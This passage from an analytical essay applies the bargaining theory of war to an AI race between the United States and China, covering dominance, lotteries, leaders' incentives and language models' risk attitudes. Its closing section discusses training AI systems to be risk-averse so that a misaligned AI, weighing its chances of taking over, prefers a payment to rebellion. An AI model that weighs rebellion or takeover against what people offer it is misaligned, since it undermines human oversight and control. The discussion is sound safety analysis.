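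The rivals in the dominance example also cared only about total control, but they could still settle because an equal split gave each an even chance of getting it. All-or-nothing values rule out a settlement when the division would last. This is a little perverse, since most people would hope for a settlement with a lasting division.

### Where such values could come from

One possible source of winner-take-all stakes is a desire for status or for power over others. Drexler lists both as limits on his optimism in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), an essay on how AI could make rivals' interests more compatible. Sharing isn't unattractive just because only one country can be first. If being first alone is worth 1 and being joint first is worth half as much, the two sides' values still add up to 1.

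Power over the rival looks more promising as an explanation, because neither side has any in an equal settlement. But a war that gives one side this power subjects the other to it. Let dominating the rival be worth $g$ more than equality, and being dominated worth $h$ less. On the scale where total victory is 1 and defeat is 0, equality is worth

$$\frac{h}{g+h}$$

At even odds and with costs of 0.2, both sides reject equality if $h$ is less than about 43 percent of $g$. Each government would have to see being dominated as less than half as bad as dominating is good. That seems unlikely for most governments, which usually talk about AI dominance as something they must not let the other side have.

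The same calculation applies to the fear that the loser will not survive. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the winner's supremacy would last almost forever and be fatal for the loser. It concludes that Washington and Beijing will race even if they know the technology is unsafe, because they regard defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. However, this argument compares racing only with defeat and leaves out a settlement that would avoid both. If defeat means elimination, then $h$ is very large, and an equal division that keeps both sides safe is worth nearly as much as victory. If the division doesn't keep them safe and one will eventually eliminate the other, the situation is the same as in the dominance example, where a range also exists. Fear of elimination can still cause a war, but through the commitment problem.

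Some goals require full control. A government might want its political system to govern everyone, or want to be certain that nobody builds a dangerous AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view on which the first actor to build superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme. Half the world's computing power would not be enough to do this.

Even governments without such ambitions might value sharing less if they fear that a divided world would be unsafe. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, discuss technologies that could make it easy to destroy humanity unless countries coordinate closely. One response they mention is to prefer a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world. Suppose both rivals believe that a divided world has a 50% chance of ending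 in catastrophe, that a world under one power would be safe, and that catastrophe is no worse than losing. An equal split is then worth 0.25 to each, less than the 0.3 each expects from war.

This seems to me the most serious reason why sharing might be worth too little, because it can apply even when the rivals are neither greedy nor fond of gambling. It is also the easiest to change, because it rests on a factual belief about divided control that joint inspections or a common safety regime could make false. The fight could also cause the catastrophe that the rivals hope sole control would prevent.

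### Whether winner-take-all competition selects for gamblers

Winner-take-all competition might also produce risk-takers over time, because cautious competitors never come first. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) tests this idea with a mathematical model of evolution. Each player inherits a lottery and draws a score from it. Players compete in random groups of equal size, and the highest scorer in each group produces all of that group's offspring, who inherit the winner's lottery.

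The result depends on the size of the groups. Suppose that, in a group of two, a safe player always scores 1 and a gambler scores 1.5 two times in three and otherwise 0. Both average 1, but the gambler wins two thirds of the time, so gamblers spread. A different gambler, who scores 2.5 one time in three and otherwise 0.25, also averages 1 but loses to the safe player two thirds of the time, so safe players spread. Winning by a large margin has no extra value in this model.

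In a larger group the second gambler does much better. As the only gambler in a group with nine safe players, it wins a third of the time, while the average member wins a tenth. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that sufficiently large groups favour tail dominance, their term for better chances of the very highest scores, regardless of the chances of lower ones. When the whole population competes in a single contest, tail dominance is not enough, and they can show that a gamble takes over only if it can reach scores that the alternative never reaches.

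A contest between the United States and China has two players, so the model gives no general reason to expect gamblers. The model's players also cannot divide the prize, so a taste for risky scores need not imply a taste for rejecting compromise. The large-group result may be more relevant to how people become leaders, since many candidates compete for one office. Dekel and Scotchmer were interested in whether human males evolved to take risks, and they call the evidence indirect at best.

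### Would the first country to build advanced AI dominate?

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and influential case that the stakes would be winner-take-all in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could advance military technology by decades in a short time. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years proved decisive against the fourth-largest army in the world. If the winner then shut down all rival AI programmes, its lead would be permanent, although *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that the winning state might not remain stable internally.

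Dominance might not require force. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens if AI makes larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. A country or trading bloc that starts with more than half of world output could then end up with over 99 percent. The United States has about a quarter today, but Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the essay estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. It leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could seize over 90 percent of the solar system's resources. Such a contest would resemble the third row of the table above.

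Forethought is most convinced by the objection that other countries copy technology. It concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop this copying, which would mean blocking many profitable sales abroad. Current American policy partly favors such sales. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, but it advocates establishing global dominance through technology exports, which help other countries catch up.

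In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies with different levels of AI technology, deployment and hardware. He ran thousands of simulations because nobody knows the right values for these variables. In some, copying and the slow pace of investment erased the early lead. In others, a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen even if AI systems didn't improve themselves, because the leader earned more and reinvested it. The follower had much better chances if it acted while the gap was small. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so his results are weak evidence of how likely dominance is in practice.

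In *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), two of the authors of *Triple Risk* argue that a country could win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field, and still be unable to dominate the losers. They imagine a ladder of capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to assume that some level gives its owner power over everyone below it. But it may take a large lead, such as level 30 against level 15, and several things could keep the lead small:

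- Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, partly because followers can train their systems on the leader's outputs.
- Foreign governments can steal models. On a five-level scale of security, people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop the most capable states.
- A rival that is about to lose can sabotage or bomb data centres.
- Very rapid progress could give one country a large lead, but it also makes that country more likely to lose control of its own systems, and then no government dominates.

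Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of this is conclusive, since AI might, for example, improve cybersecurity. The point about sabotage is less reassuring than the others, because sabotage is a form of the fighting that a settlement is supposed to prevent. If only an attack can stop the leader, a peaceful division would not have been stable.

They use payoff tables to show what their doubts imply. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other does. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because it may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the strict sense. With these numbers, racing is still better than restraint if the rival races and equally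 good if it doesn't. Their case therefore depends on the further argument that a country can influence whether its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise treats the size of the winner's advantage as one of several variables that determine whether a moratorium serves a state's interests.

Doubts about dominance affect the bargaining range in two ways. If victory in a war may not bring control, war is worth less. But if nobody is likely to dominate after a settlement either, rivals with all-or-nothing values get less from settling. Let $w$ be the chance that one of them ends up dominant after a war, and $d$ the chance after an equal settlement, with neither side favoured. At even odds and costs of 0.2, such rivals prefer to settle if

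$$\frac{d}{2} > \frac{w}{2} - 0.2, \quad \text{or} \quad w - d < 0.4$$

Suppose a war would produce a dominant power 80 percent of the time. The rivals settle if a settlement would produce one 50 percent of the time, but fight if it would do so only 30 percent of the time. Their choice depends on how much more likely a war is than a settlement to produce a dominant power, and most of the debate about winning the AI race doesn't address this difference.

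### What abundance does to half a share

If AI increases total resources enormously, half of the gains might be almost as good as all of them. Drexler makes this argument for a thousandfold increase. Suppose each side has 1 unit today and AI raises the total from 2 to 2,000. The loser of a war keeps its 1 unit and the winner gets the rest. If utility is the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling is worth the same, half of the total is worth about 91 percent as much as victory. If the total rose only from 2 to 4, half would be worth 63 percent as much.

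With the larger total, even odds and costs of 0.2, each side would accept fewer than 10 of the 2,000 units rather than fight. Drexler thinks the logarithm understates the effect. Most people with $100,000 a year would care much more about getting a second $100,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

The argument depends on what the two sides want resources for. Rendall and colleagues suggest that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, though they cite the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI cannot end it. Bostrom and colleagues say some kinds of economic inequality might become irrelevant while others matter more. Greater wealth does not allow both sides to rank first or make power over a rival easier to share. Drexler believes that each side could defend itself even if the other had far more resources, but he leaves the full argument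 for elsewhere.

Abundance also doesn't help if a government, or a group that controls one, wants as much of something as possible. Half the solar system is then worth exactly half as much as all of it. The bargaining range still exists but, as with the 1,000-dollar prize, it may be a smaller fraction of the whole.

Trade could make a share more valuable even to such people. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a world in which each person can spend resources on a private good that only they value or a common good that everyone values. In its example, people value the private good a thousand times as much, but if they all agree to spend their resources on the common good, each gets a million times as much of it, which leaves everyone a thousand times better off.

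Two rivals would gain far less, because pooling their halves only doubles the amount of the common good. Pooling is worthwhile if each values a unit of the common good more than half as much as a unit of the private good. If each values it 70 percent as much, an equal settlement is worth 0.7 to each side instead of 0.5. Peace is then worth 1.4 to the two sides together, while the whole prize is worth 1 to a single winner.

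## Why rivals who like risk could draw lots instead of fighting

If two rivals each prefer an even chance of everything to a certain half, they can toss a coin for the prize. The toss gives them the same gamble as an evenly matched war, without the deaths and damage. This is the most serious objection to the idea that a liking for risk causes war.

### A draw beats a war for every attitude to risk

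In the 100-dollar example, a fight leaves the winner 80 dollars better off and the loser 20 dollars worse off. A fair coin toss gives the winner 100 dollars and costs the loser nothing. The odds are the same and each outcome is 20 dollars better with the coin, so anyone who prefers more money to less prefers the coin. For every $\rho$, the coin has a utility of 0.5 for each player and the fight has a utility of 0.3.

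The odds of the draw don't have to match the odds of the war exactly. If a draw gives A the whole prize with probability $q$, both sides prefer it to war when

$$p - c_A < q < p + c_B$$

These limits are the same as those of the bargaining range for risk-neutral rivals, but they apply to a chance of winning the whole prize instead of a share of it. Two rivals with a $\rho$ of 2 could not agree on any division of the 100 dollars, but both would rather draw lots than fight if A's chance of winning were between 30 and 70 percent.

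On the graph of the utility frontier, these draws lie on the straight line between the frontier's two ends. The two sides' utilities add up to 1 everywhere on that line but only to $1 - c_A - c_B$ at the war point, so war lies below the line if it costs anything. This holds even when the sides like risk, because liking risk changes the frontier's curve but not the line.

The same reasoning applies to Strongland, which had a $\rho$ of 3 and turned down a guaranteed 80 percent of the spoils. It would accept an 80 percent chance of all of them, because it values that lottery at 0.8 and war at 0.7. Weakville would also do better, getting 0.2 from the lottery instead of 0.1 from war. An unbreakable treaty would therefore keep the peace even with a country that likes to gamble, if it provided for drawing lots.

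### Why the loser would not accept the result

Fearon suggested drawing lots only for issues that cannot be divided, and noted that Mafia dons have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He did not apply the idea to states that like risk.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes don't explain why states fight. Suppose that two states dispute a territory that they cannot divide, and that a war would destroy a fraction $d$ of its value. If A would win with probability $p$, war is worth $p(1-d)$ to A and $(1-p)(1-d)$ to B. If they instead agree to award the territory at random with the same probabilities, the draw is worth $p$ to A and $1-p$ to B, which is better for both. Powell thinks they fight because they cannot commit themselves to accept the result of the draw. He compares the draw to arbitration between two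 firms, which saves both the cost of a trial but is of little use if the loser can still go to court.

Powell also says that states that like risk could draw lots instead of fighting, and credits Fearon with pointing this out in correspondence. So Fearon helped show that the assumption about risk is unnecessary if states can bind themselves to the result. For Powell, this leaves only the two explanations for war that Fearon found convincing.

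Rivals need a draw only when they like risk so much that no division of the prize satisfies both, and in those cases at least one of them will have a reason to break the promise to accept the result. This is because every draw ends in some division, even if one side gets the whole prize, and at least one side would rather fight than accept it. At $\rho = 2$, the loser of a coin toss for everything has 0 and expects 0.3 from war. If the winner instead gets 75 percent and the loser 25, the draw is worth 0.31 to each side beforehand, which is slightly better than war, but the loser values its quarter at only 0.06 afterward.

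Powell's reduction seems right to me, but this commitment problem differs from the familiar one, in which a state grows stronger and then breaks its word. Here the loser of the draw breaks its word because it can fight as well as before and has much less to protect. The draw would hold only if it made fighting less attractive to the loser. If the loser gets nothing and war lowers its payoff by 0.2, its chance of winning a war has to fall from 50 to 20 percent.

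### What people do when they lose the toss

Experiments suggest that people keep such promises more often than this reasoning implies. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), 198 students competed in fixed pairs for 30 rounds, each with a prize of 100 francs, worth one dollar. A fair coin toss provisionally gave the prize to one player, but either player could reject the result and force a contest, in which each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the pair's total spending. A risk-neutral player who cares only about money expects to gain 25 francs from the contest, and so should never accept losing the toss.

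Losers nevertheless accepted 58 percent of the time when the toss was automatic and 61 percent when the pair had chosen it for free. When each player had to pay 5 francs to see the toss, losers accepted 78 percent of the time. Kimbrough and colleagues think the best explanation is that paying signals a willingness to cooperate. But the fee did not reduce conflict overall, because both players paid it in only 26 percent of rounds. Pairs therefore avoided the contest 20 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent when the toss was automatic.

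A loser in this experiment could expect to win many of the later tosses if the partner kept cooperating, but a contest over advanced AI may have no later rounds. The analysis covers rounds 5 to 29, partly because behaviour changed near the end, so it leaves out the last round, the one most like a one-time contest. Different cut-offs gave similar results, but the participants were students giving up a dollar, so it is hard to infer much about governments.

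In *Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) ran another experiment, with 180 participants, in which the toss was binding and one player's spending counted for more than the other's. When it counted one and a half times as much, both players should have preferred a fair coin to the contest, and pairs used the coin 63 percent of the time. When it counted four times as much, the stronger player should have refused the coin, expecting 64 francs from the contest and only 50 from the coin, but pairs still used it 40 percent of the time.

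The weaker player in these unequal pairs could expect only 4 francs from the contest, so both players would have done better with a coin weighted to give the stronger one between a 64 and a 96 percent chance of winning. Two governments would have a similar problem, because an even draw may look fair but be worse than war for the stronger one.

### Why states almost never draw lots

People settle some valuable disputes by chance. Kimbrough and colleagues mention that the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's played rock-paper-scissors for a contract to sell $17.8 million worth of art, and that some jurisdictions decide tied elections with a coin toss. In these cases, laws make fighting over the result a poor option for the loser. As a possible example between states, they give the oracle at Delphi, whose answers they regard as effectively random. They suggest that Greek city-states accepted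 its advice as long as none of them was much stronger than the others, but the dispute they use to illustrate this, between Athens and Sparta, is hypothetical.

A clearer case of states agreeing to draw lots involved stakes too small to fight a war over. The 1815 rules on diplomatic rank, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Section 35 Diplomatic Representatives*, provided for a ballot to decide the order in which ministers signed certain treaties between several powers.

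Domestic politics makes drawing lots harder when the stakes are larger. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon remarks that alternating between the two candidates would have violated so many conventions that it was domestically unworkable. A coin toss would be at least as hard to defend. A leader who lost a province that way would have to explain why he agreed to the toss, and he couldn't claim to have fought for the province, as he could after losing a war.

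The two sides also have to agree on the odds. If war costs each of them 0.02 and both know they are evenly matched, the coin has to give A between a 48 and a 52 percent chance. But if each government thinks it has a 53 percent chance of winning a war, each wants at least a 51 percent chance in the draw, and no coin can give both of them that. A government that prefers unknown odds to known ones might also turn down the coin. When war costs this little, the draw saves the two sides only 0.04 between them, so they gain nothing if they have to spend more than that on monitoring the result.

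States may also rarely draw lots because they rarely like risk. A risk-averse government would rather divide a prize fairly than draw lots for all of it. A risk-seeking government would want lotteries even in disputes that nobody would fight over, and would offer, for example, to draw lots for double its fishing quota or none. Governments generally don't do this. I take this as weak evidence that few of them like risk over ordinary stakes, since the embarrassment of losing a draw would put off a risk-seeking government too.

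### Could a race serve as the draw?

Suppose the United States and China drew lots for the right to build superintelligence. The loser would have to leave its data centres idle while its rival became more powerful. It would still have its engineers, chips and missiles, and its best time to break the agreement would be immediately, before the winner's lead grew.

A race might avoid this problem. Luck partly determines which country finishes first, and if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, the loser's consent no longer matters. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) ask how fighting can resolve a commitment problem without destroying either side. A race with a decisive winner might resolve one without fighting. Two governments that like risk could then see the race as a self-enforcing lottery. This is speculation based on the bargaining model, and it has several weaknesses.

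A race costs much more than a coin toss. The contests in the experiments resemble races, since each player buys a better chance of winning. In theory, two equal players competing for 100 francs each spend 25, so each expects to come away with 25 francs, compared with 50 from a fair coin toss. The participants in *Parity Promotes Peace* spent even more than the theory implies. At the theoretical level of spending, a race for 100 dollars would be worth 25 dollars to each side, less than the 30 dollars each expects from a fight.

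An AI race could also end in a catastrophe for both sides. Let the probability of this be $r$, and suppose that the race costs each side only 0.05. At even odds the race is worth

$$\frac{1-r}{2} - 0.05$$

to each of them, which is better than a war worth 0.3 only if $r$ is below 30 percent. This treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing. If it is as far below losing as winning is above it, $r$ has to be below 10 percent. An enforceable coin toss would be worth 0.5 and would not require anyone to hurry.

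Timing is a more basic difficulty. Suppose A pulls ahead and now has an 80 percent chance of winning the race, but each side would still have an even chance in a war fought today. B expects at most 0.2 from continuing the race and 0.3 from war, so it attacks. A could offer B a share of the gains, but B knows that A could take the share back after winning.

Powell derives a condition for when such offers fail. If two risk-neutral states care enough about the future, and A's chance of winning a war is about to rise by $\Delta$, B prefers to fight now if

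$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a side has a reason to attack now when it expects its rival's chance of winning a war to rise by more than 25 percentage points. A decisive strategic advantage would raise that chance by much more from even odds. So the advantage that would let the winner of the race enforce the result also gives the losing side a reason to attack before the race is over.

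The race could still end without a war if A's lead opened too suddenly for B to react, or if B had no effective way to attack. But if the lead stayed small, nobody could enforce the result. Very rapid progress could open a large lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such progress to make a loss of control more likely. A race is therefore most likely to work as a lottery when it is also especially dangerous.

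### What would make a draw hold

Holding the draw would be easy. Each government could submit a sealed number, and whether the sum was odd or even would decide the winner. Getting the loser to comply would be much harder. Verification alone would not be enough, because the loser of a draw for the whole prize would rather break the agreement even if the winner kept it, and might do so openly.

Inspections would help against secret building. Suppose that a loser who keeps building has an even chance of winning everything if inspectors miss it, and ends up with nothing if they catch it. If the agreement gives the loser a quarter of the prize as consolation, a risk-neutral loser complies if inspectors would catch it at least half the time. A loser with a $\rho$ of 2 complies only if they would catch it at least 87.5 percent of the time, because it values a quarter of the prize so little compared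 with the whole. Consolation prizes are therefore a weak incentive for risk-seeking rivals. With no consolation prize, detection would have to be certain, or punishment would have to leave the loser worse off than if it had accepted the result.

A larger consolation prize adds a second promise to enforce, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could take the prize back. The loser would need some way to defend its share, and whatever it used for defence might also help it break the agreement.

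The rivals could instead put part of the prize out of reach before the draw, for example by placing their most advanced chips under joint control and handing them to the winner afterwards. An AI system might monitor both countries' data centres, then release computing power to the winner and cut off the loser. It would have to withstand sabotage by a government that knows it well, and act before that government could seize the chips or start a war. Both sides would also have to trust it before the draw. That trust would be another gamble, because a system that could hold a great power to a lost draw would have much of the power the rivals were competing for.

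A contract that depends on later events might need less enforcement than a coin toss. A toss reveals nothing about who would win a war, so the loser's prospects in a fight stay the same. Suppose instead that the rivals are evenly matched today but expect to learn next year which of them has an 80 percent chance of winning a war. They agree that the stronger side will then get everything. Each values this agreement at 0.5, which is better than fighting now. When the news arrives, the weaker side has a 20 percent chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by breaking the agreement.

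This works because the event that decides the contract also changes the odds of a war. Passing a test of AI progress might not change those odds. If the treaty gave everything to the first country whose system passed an agreed test, the other might still be as strong as before in a war fought that day, and would then have the same reason to attack as the loser of a coin toss. Both countries would also have an incentive to build systems that do well on the test and little else.

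## Leaders, firms and AI advisers whose attitude to risk differs from the state's

The calculations so far treat a state as one actor with one attitude to risk. In practice a leader decides, and a settlement that is good for the country may end that leader's career. A risk-averse country can then act as if it were risk-seeking. Writers who apply the bargaining theory to AI tend to leave this out. Goldstein, for example, sets aside the motives of particular leaders because nobody can say much about them in advance.

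### A leader who survives only after victory

Suppose that a risk-neutral country has a 30 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1 by going to war, and that the war would cause it losses worth 0.2, win or lose. War is worth 0.1 to the country, so it would accept a compromise that gave it a fifth of the prize. Its leader cares only about staying in office, which is worth 1 to him, and he will lose office after any compromise or defeat. War is therefore worth 0.3 to him and any compromise is worth nothing, so he would refuse even 90 percent of the prize. He refuses because other people bear the war's losses and he gets nothing from a good compromise, not because he is especially fond of gambling.

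The leader could be more reluctant to fight if defeat would leave him worse off than a compromise. If he would go to prison after losing a war but retire after a compromise, he fights only if prison is less than about 43 percent as bad for him as office is good. This restraint disappears if his opponents would also imprison him after a compromise.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace such behaviour to the way citizens control their leaders. Citizens know less than the leader about a foreign war, so they have to judge him by its outcome. The threat of dismissal deters reckless interventions, but it also leads a leader who is losing to "gamble for resurrection" by continuing a war that well-informed citizens would end.

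In *War and Punishment*, Goemans expects democracies and autocracies to get out of wars they are not winning. He thinks regimes in between, which exclude much of the population from power, are more likely to carry on because their leaders see little extra risk in doing so.

### How majority support creates a taste for gambling

Downs and Rocke's explanation needs a leader who knows more than the citizens. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) show that leaders may gamble even when everyone knows the same things.

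In their model, countries A and B dispute a prize, and A's share is $x$. Each leader answers to a selectorate, the group whose support keeps a leader in office, and needs the support of more than half of its members. Each member of A's selectorate supports the leader with probability $x$. In B the probability is $\alpha(1-x)$, so a higher $\alpha$ means that B's selectorate is easier to satisfy. Both leaders care only about staying in office. With $n$ members, the chance that A's leader survives is approximately

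$$u_A(x) = \Phi\left[\sqrt{n}\,(x - 0.5)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If $n$ is 200, A's leader has an 8 percent chance of surviving with 40 percent of the prize, a 50 percent chance with half and a 92 percent chance with 60 percent. (An exact calculation would make the curve even steeper.)

This curve is convex below one half. A leader heading for 40 percent of the prize would rather have an even chance of 20 or 60 percent, because the gamble raises his chance of survival from 8 to 46 percent. The curve is concave above one half, so a leader there has no reason to gamble. Fearon remarked that compulsive gamblers are rare among leaders. Goemans and Fey point out that this does not cover a leader who gambles when he is losing, because the same leader dislikes risk when things are going well.

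Both leaders know the conflict's average result. A's leader can make an offer or gamble, and B's leader can respond to an offer by accepting it or gambling. A gamble leaves the average result unchanged but spreads the possible results further apart, as when a general weakens one part of the front to attack at another. The table applies the model to a case where B is losing and expects 20 percent of the prize, and each selectorate has 200 members.

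| | B's selectorate is hard to satisfy ($\alpha$ = 0.75) | B's selectorate is easy to satisfy ($\alpha$ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Share that gives B's leader an even chance of survival | 67% | 40% |
| Best gamble for B's leader | 24% chance of getting 82% of the prize, otherwise nothing | 41% chance of getting 49% of the prize, otherwise nothing |
| Smallest share B's leader accepts instead of gambling | 60% | 38% |
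| Chance that A's leader survives after conceding that share | 8% | 95% |
| Chance that A's leader survives if B gambles | 76% | 82% |
| Result | War | Settlement |

When B's selectorate is hard to satisfy, A would have to give 60 percent of the prize to settle with a rival that can expect only 20 percent from the conflict. A's leader would almost certainly lose power if he did, so he lets B gamble. Goemans and Fey prove that, with a large enough selectorate and a losing B, war follows if $\alpha$ is below 1 and a settlement follows if it is above 1. A's leader needs half the prize for an even chance of survival and B's leader needs $1/(2\alpha)$, so these shares add up to more than the whole prize exactly when $\alpha$ is below 1. This resembles the earlier condition for an empty bargaining range, except that here the citizens need not like risk.

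The basic model leaves out the costs of war, but moderate costs would not change the result, because the leader who gambles strictly prefers to do so. The order of moves matters more. If B is doing well and A's leader is in danger, A's leader gambles, even in some cases where a concession from B would make both leaders safer, because only A can make offers.

The S shape also depends on members of the selectorate deciding independently. If they all follow one another, A's leader survives with probability $x$, so the S becomes a straight line and he has no reason to gamble.

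### Germany's gamble in 1917

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, attacking neutral ships as well as enemy ones. By then German leaders expected to lose a long war. They also expected a poor peace to bring down the monarchy, because workers wanted a reward for their sacrifices and the ruling elite refused to share power. That left only annexed land and payments from defeated enemies as ways to reward them. British leaders could offer political reform instead, and a law of 1918 more than doubled the number of voters. In the model's terms, $\alpha$ was below 1 for Germany.

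Germany's submarine campaign might force Britain to negotiate, but it would probably bring the United States into the war. Field Marshal Hindenburg told his colleagues to expect American entry, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg called the campaign an all-or-nothing gamble. The British government knew that the campaign might come, yet it offered terms it knew Germany would reject.

Goemans and Fey argue that the usual explanations fit poorly. Germany could hardly have been signalling its resolve, because it had begun two such campaigns before and stopped both under pressure from neutral countries. It also did not seem mainly afraid that its enemies would break a peace agreement, since it was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, even though doing so would have made Germany harder to defend.

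This is one case, chosen to illustrate the mechanism, and Goemans and Fey say it cannot replace a larger test. Their weakest claim is that the submarine campaign did not improve Germany's prospects on average. Several German leaders thought it was the only remaining way to win, and a government that cared only about the country might have made the same choice if it thought defeat was otherwise certain. When Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the navy asked him what he expected to happen by autumn without the submarines, and this reply is the best evidence that the campaign was a gamble.

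Goemans and Fey also suggest that Germany's attack at Verdun in 1916 and its offensives of 1918 were part of a series of gambles. A leader who needs a victory to survive has little to lose by trying again, and so would be especially unlikely to accept the result of a lost coin toss.

### Do heads of AI firms and projects have similar payoffs?

The head of an AI firm can influence how fast the firm builds and what risks it takes, but does not decide whether a country goes to war. Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Executives paid in stock options have even less to lose, because an option pays the amount by which the share price exceeds a fixed level, or nothing if it doesn't.

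Suppose a firm is worth 100 if it develops AI cautiously. If it hurries, it has an even chance of being worth 180 or of causing an accident that makes it worthless and costs the public 1,000. A risk-neutral shareholder prefers caution, since hurrying is worth only 90 on average. An executive whose options pay the amount by which the firm's value exceeds 100 gets nothing from caution and an average of 40 from hurrying. Neither has a financial reason to count the public's loss.

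An executive who owns shares outright has the shareholder's incentives, and a founder who controls most of the votes does not have to fear dismissal. The comparison between a particular head of an AI firm and the German leaders of 1917 is only a hypothesis until we know how that executive is paid, who can dismiss them, and whether coming second would lead to dismissal.

If coming second and agreeing to a joint programme would both end a national AI project, its head could face the same choice as a leader who survives only after victory, even without owning shares. A treaty that gave the project new work, such as checking the other side's compliance, would change that choice.

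People can oppose a settlement without liking risk. A treaty that limits AI may reduce a firm's profits, while the state bears most of the losses from a conflict, so even a very cautious executive might oppose the treaty.

### How language models choose between gambles

Governments could also ask language models what to offer a rival and when to refuse a deal. The models' attitudes to risk would then affect the advice. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured these attitudes by having models choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They estimated the guaranteed amount at which each model switched. Because the tokens came in whole numbers, an estimate of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral.

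OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, which indicates risk aversion. GPT-5.6 scored 9.49 and, like most of the other recent models, was close to risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues think this is because newer models more often calculate the expected value and follow it, whatever scenario the numbers appear in. Older models could do the calculation too, but the scenario more often led them to choose against the result.

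There were exceptions:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 9.10 when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a person. It was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen more realistic scenarios.
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person, but GPT-5.6 scored the same for both.
- Four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose from 10 dollars to 10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10 percent of the expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes and 24 percent at the highest.

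These attitudes are not always stable. Opus 5's score changed by as much as 1.46 tokens depending on whether the certain amounts appeared together or separately. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer a question about its own autonomy 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first, but 1 percent when the certain option came first.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that most models took the certain option when both options had the same expected value. This is compatible with the near-neutral scores, because a risk-neutral model could choose either option. The models were also much less loss-averse than people, who usually weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

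*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that models have stable risk "personalities", whereas Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the stability they found comes from a simple calculation. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that models' appetite for risk depended on how the scenario was described. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two older OpenAI models were more risk-averse than the people they were simulating, and their answers differed between English and Chinese. Two governments could therefore get different advice from the same model if they described the scenario differently or asked in different languages.

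### What this means for a government that takes their advice

Mikaelson and colleagues used only hypothetical gambles with even odds, none of which involved war or diplomacy. If their results carried over to those settings, advice from most current models would not remove the bargaining range, since risk-neutral rivals with common beliefs always have one.

However, a neutral adviser could be too bold for a cautious state, because it would reject some small shares that the state would accept to avoid a fight. The difference matters more when the rivals do not know each other's costs, as in the earlier example of a single demand.

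A model that maximises whatever number it is given might also give different advice if an official described the same deal in computing power instead of income.

A cautious adviser makes peace easier but may get worse terms. Opus 5's choices for a person imply a $\rho$ of roughly 0.8. At even odds and with costs of 0.2, such an adviser would accept as little as 22 percent of the prize, while a risk-neutral one would require 30 percent. Each government therefore has a reason to choose an adviser bolder than its rival's. If both chose advisers that liked risk enough, no settlement would be acceptable to both advisers.

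### Training AI systems to prefer bargains

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose making AI systems cautious on purpose. They are concerned with bargains between people and an AI whose goals differ from theirs. Suppose the AI thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent a rebellion. They suggest training it instead to approximate

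$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

where $w$ is its wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, so enormous wealth adds almost nothing. An AI with this function prefers a 51 percent chance of about 394 dollars to a 50 percent chance of the universe. The proposal fails if the AI is more confident of a successful rebellion than of getting paid. An AI that is too risk-averse might also prefer stealing a small sum, with little chance of failure, to earning a larger one.

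This attitude would be disastrous in an adviser to a state, because a rival that knew of it could buy almost anything from the state for very little. The adviser would recommend giving up a 30 percent chance of any sum, however large, for 36 dollars. An adviser 10,000 times less risk-averse would still recommend giving it up for about 357,000 dollars.

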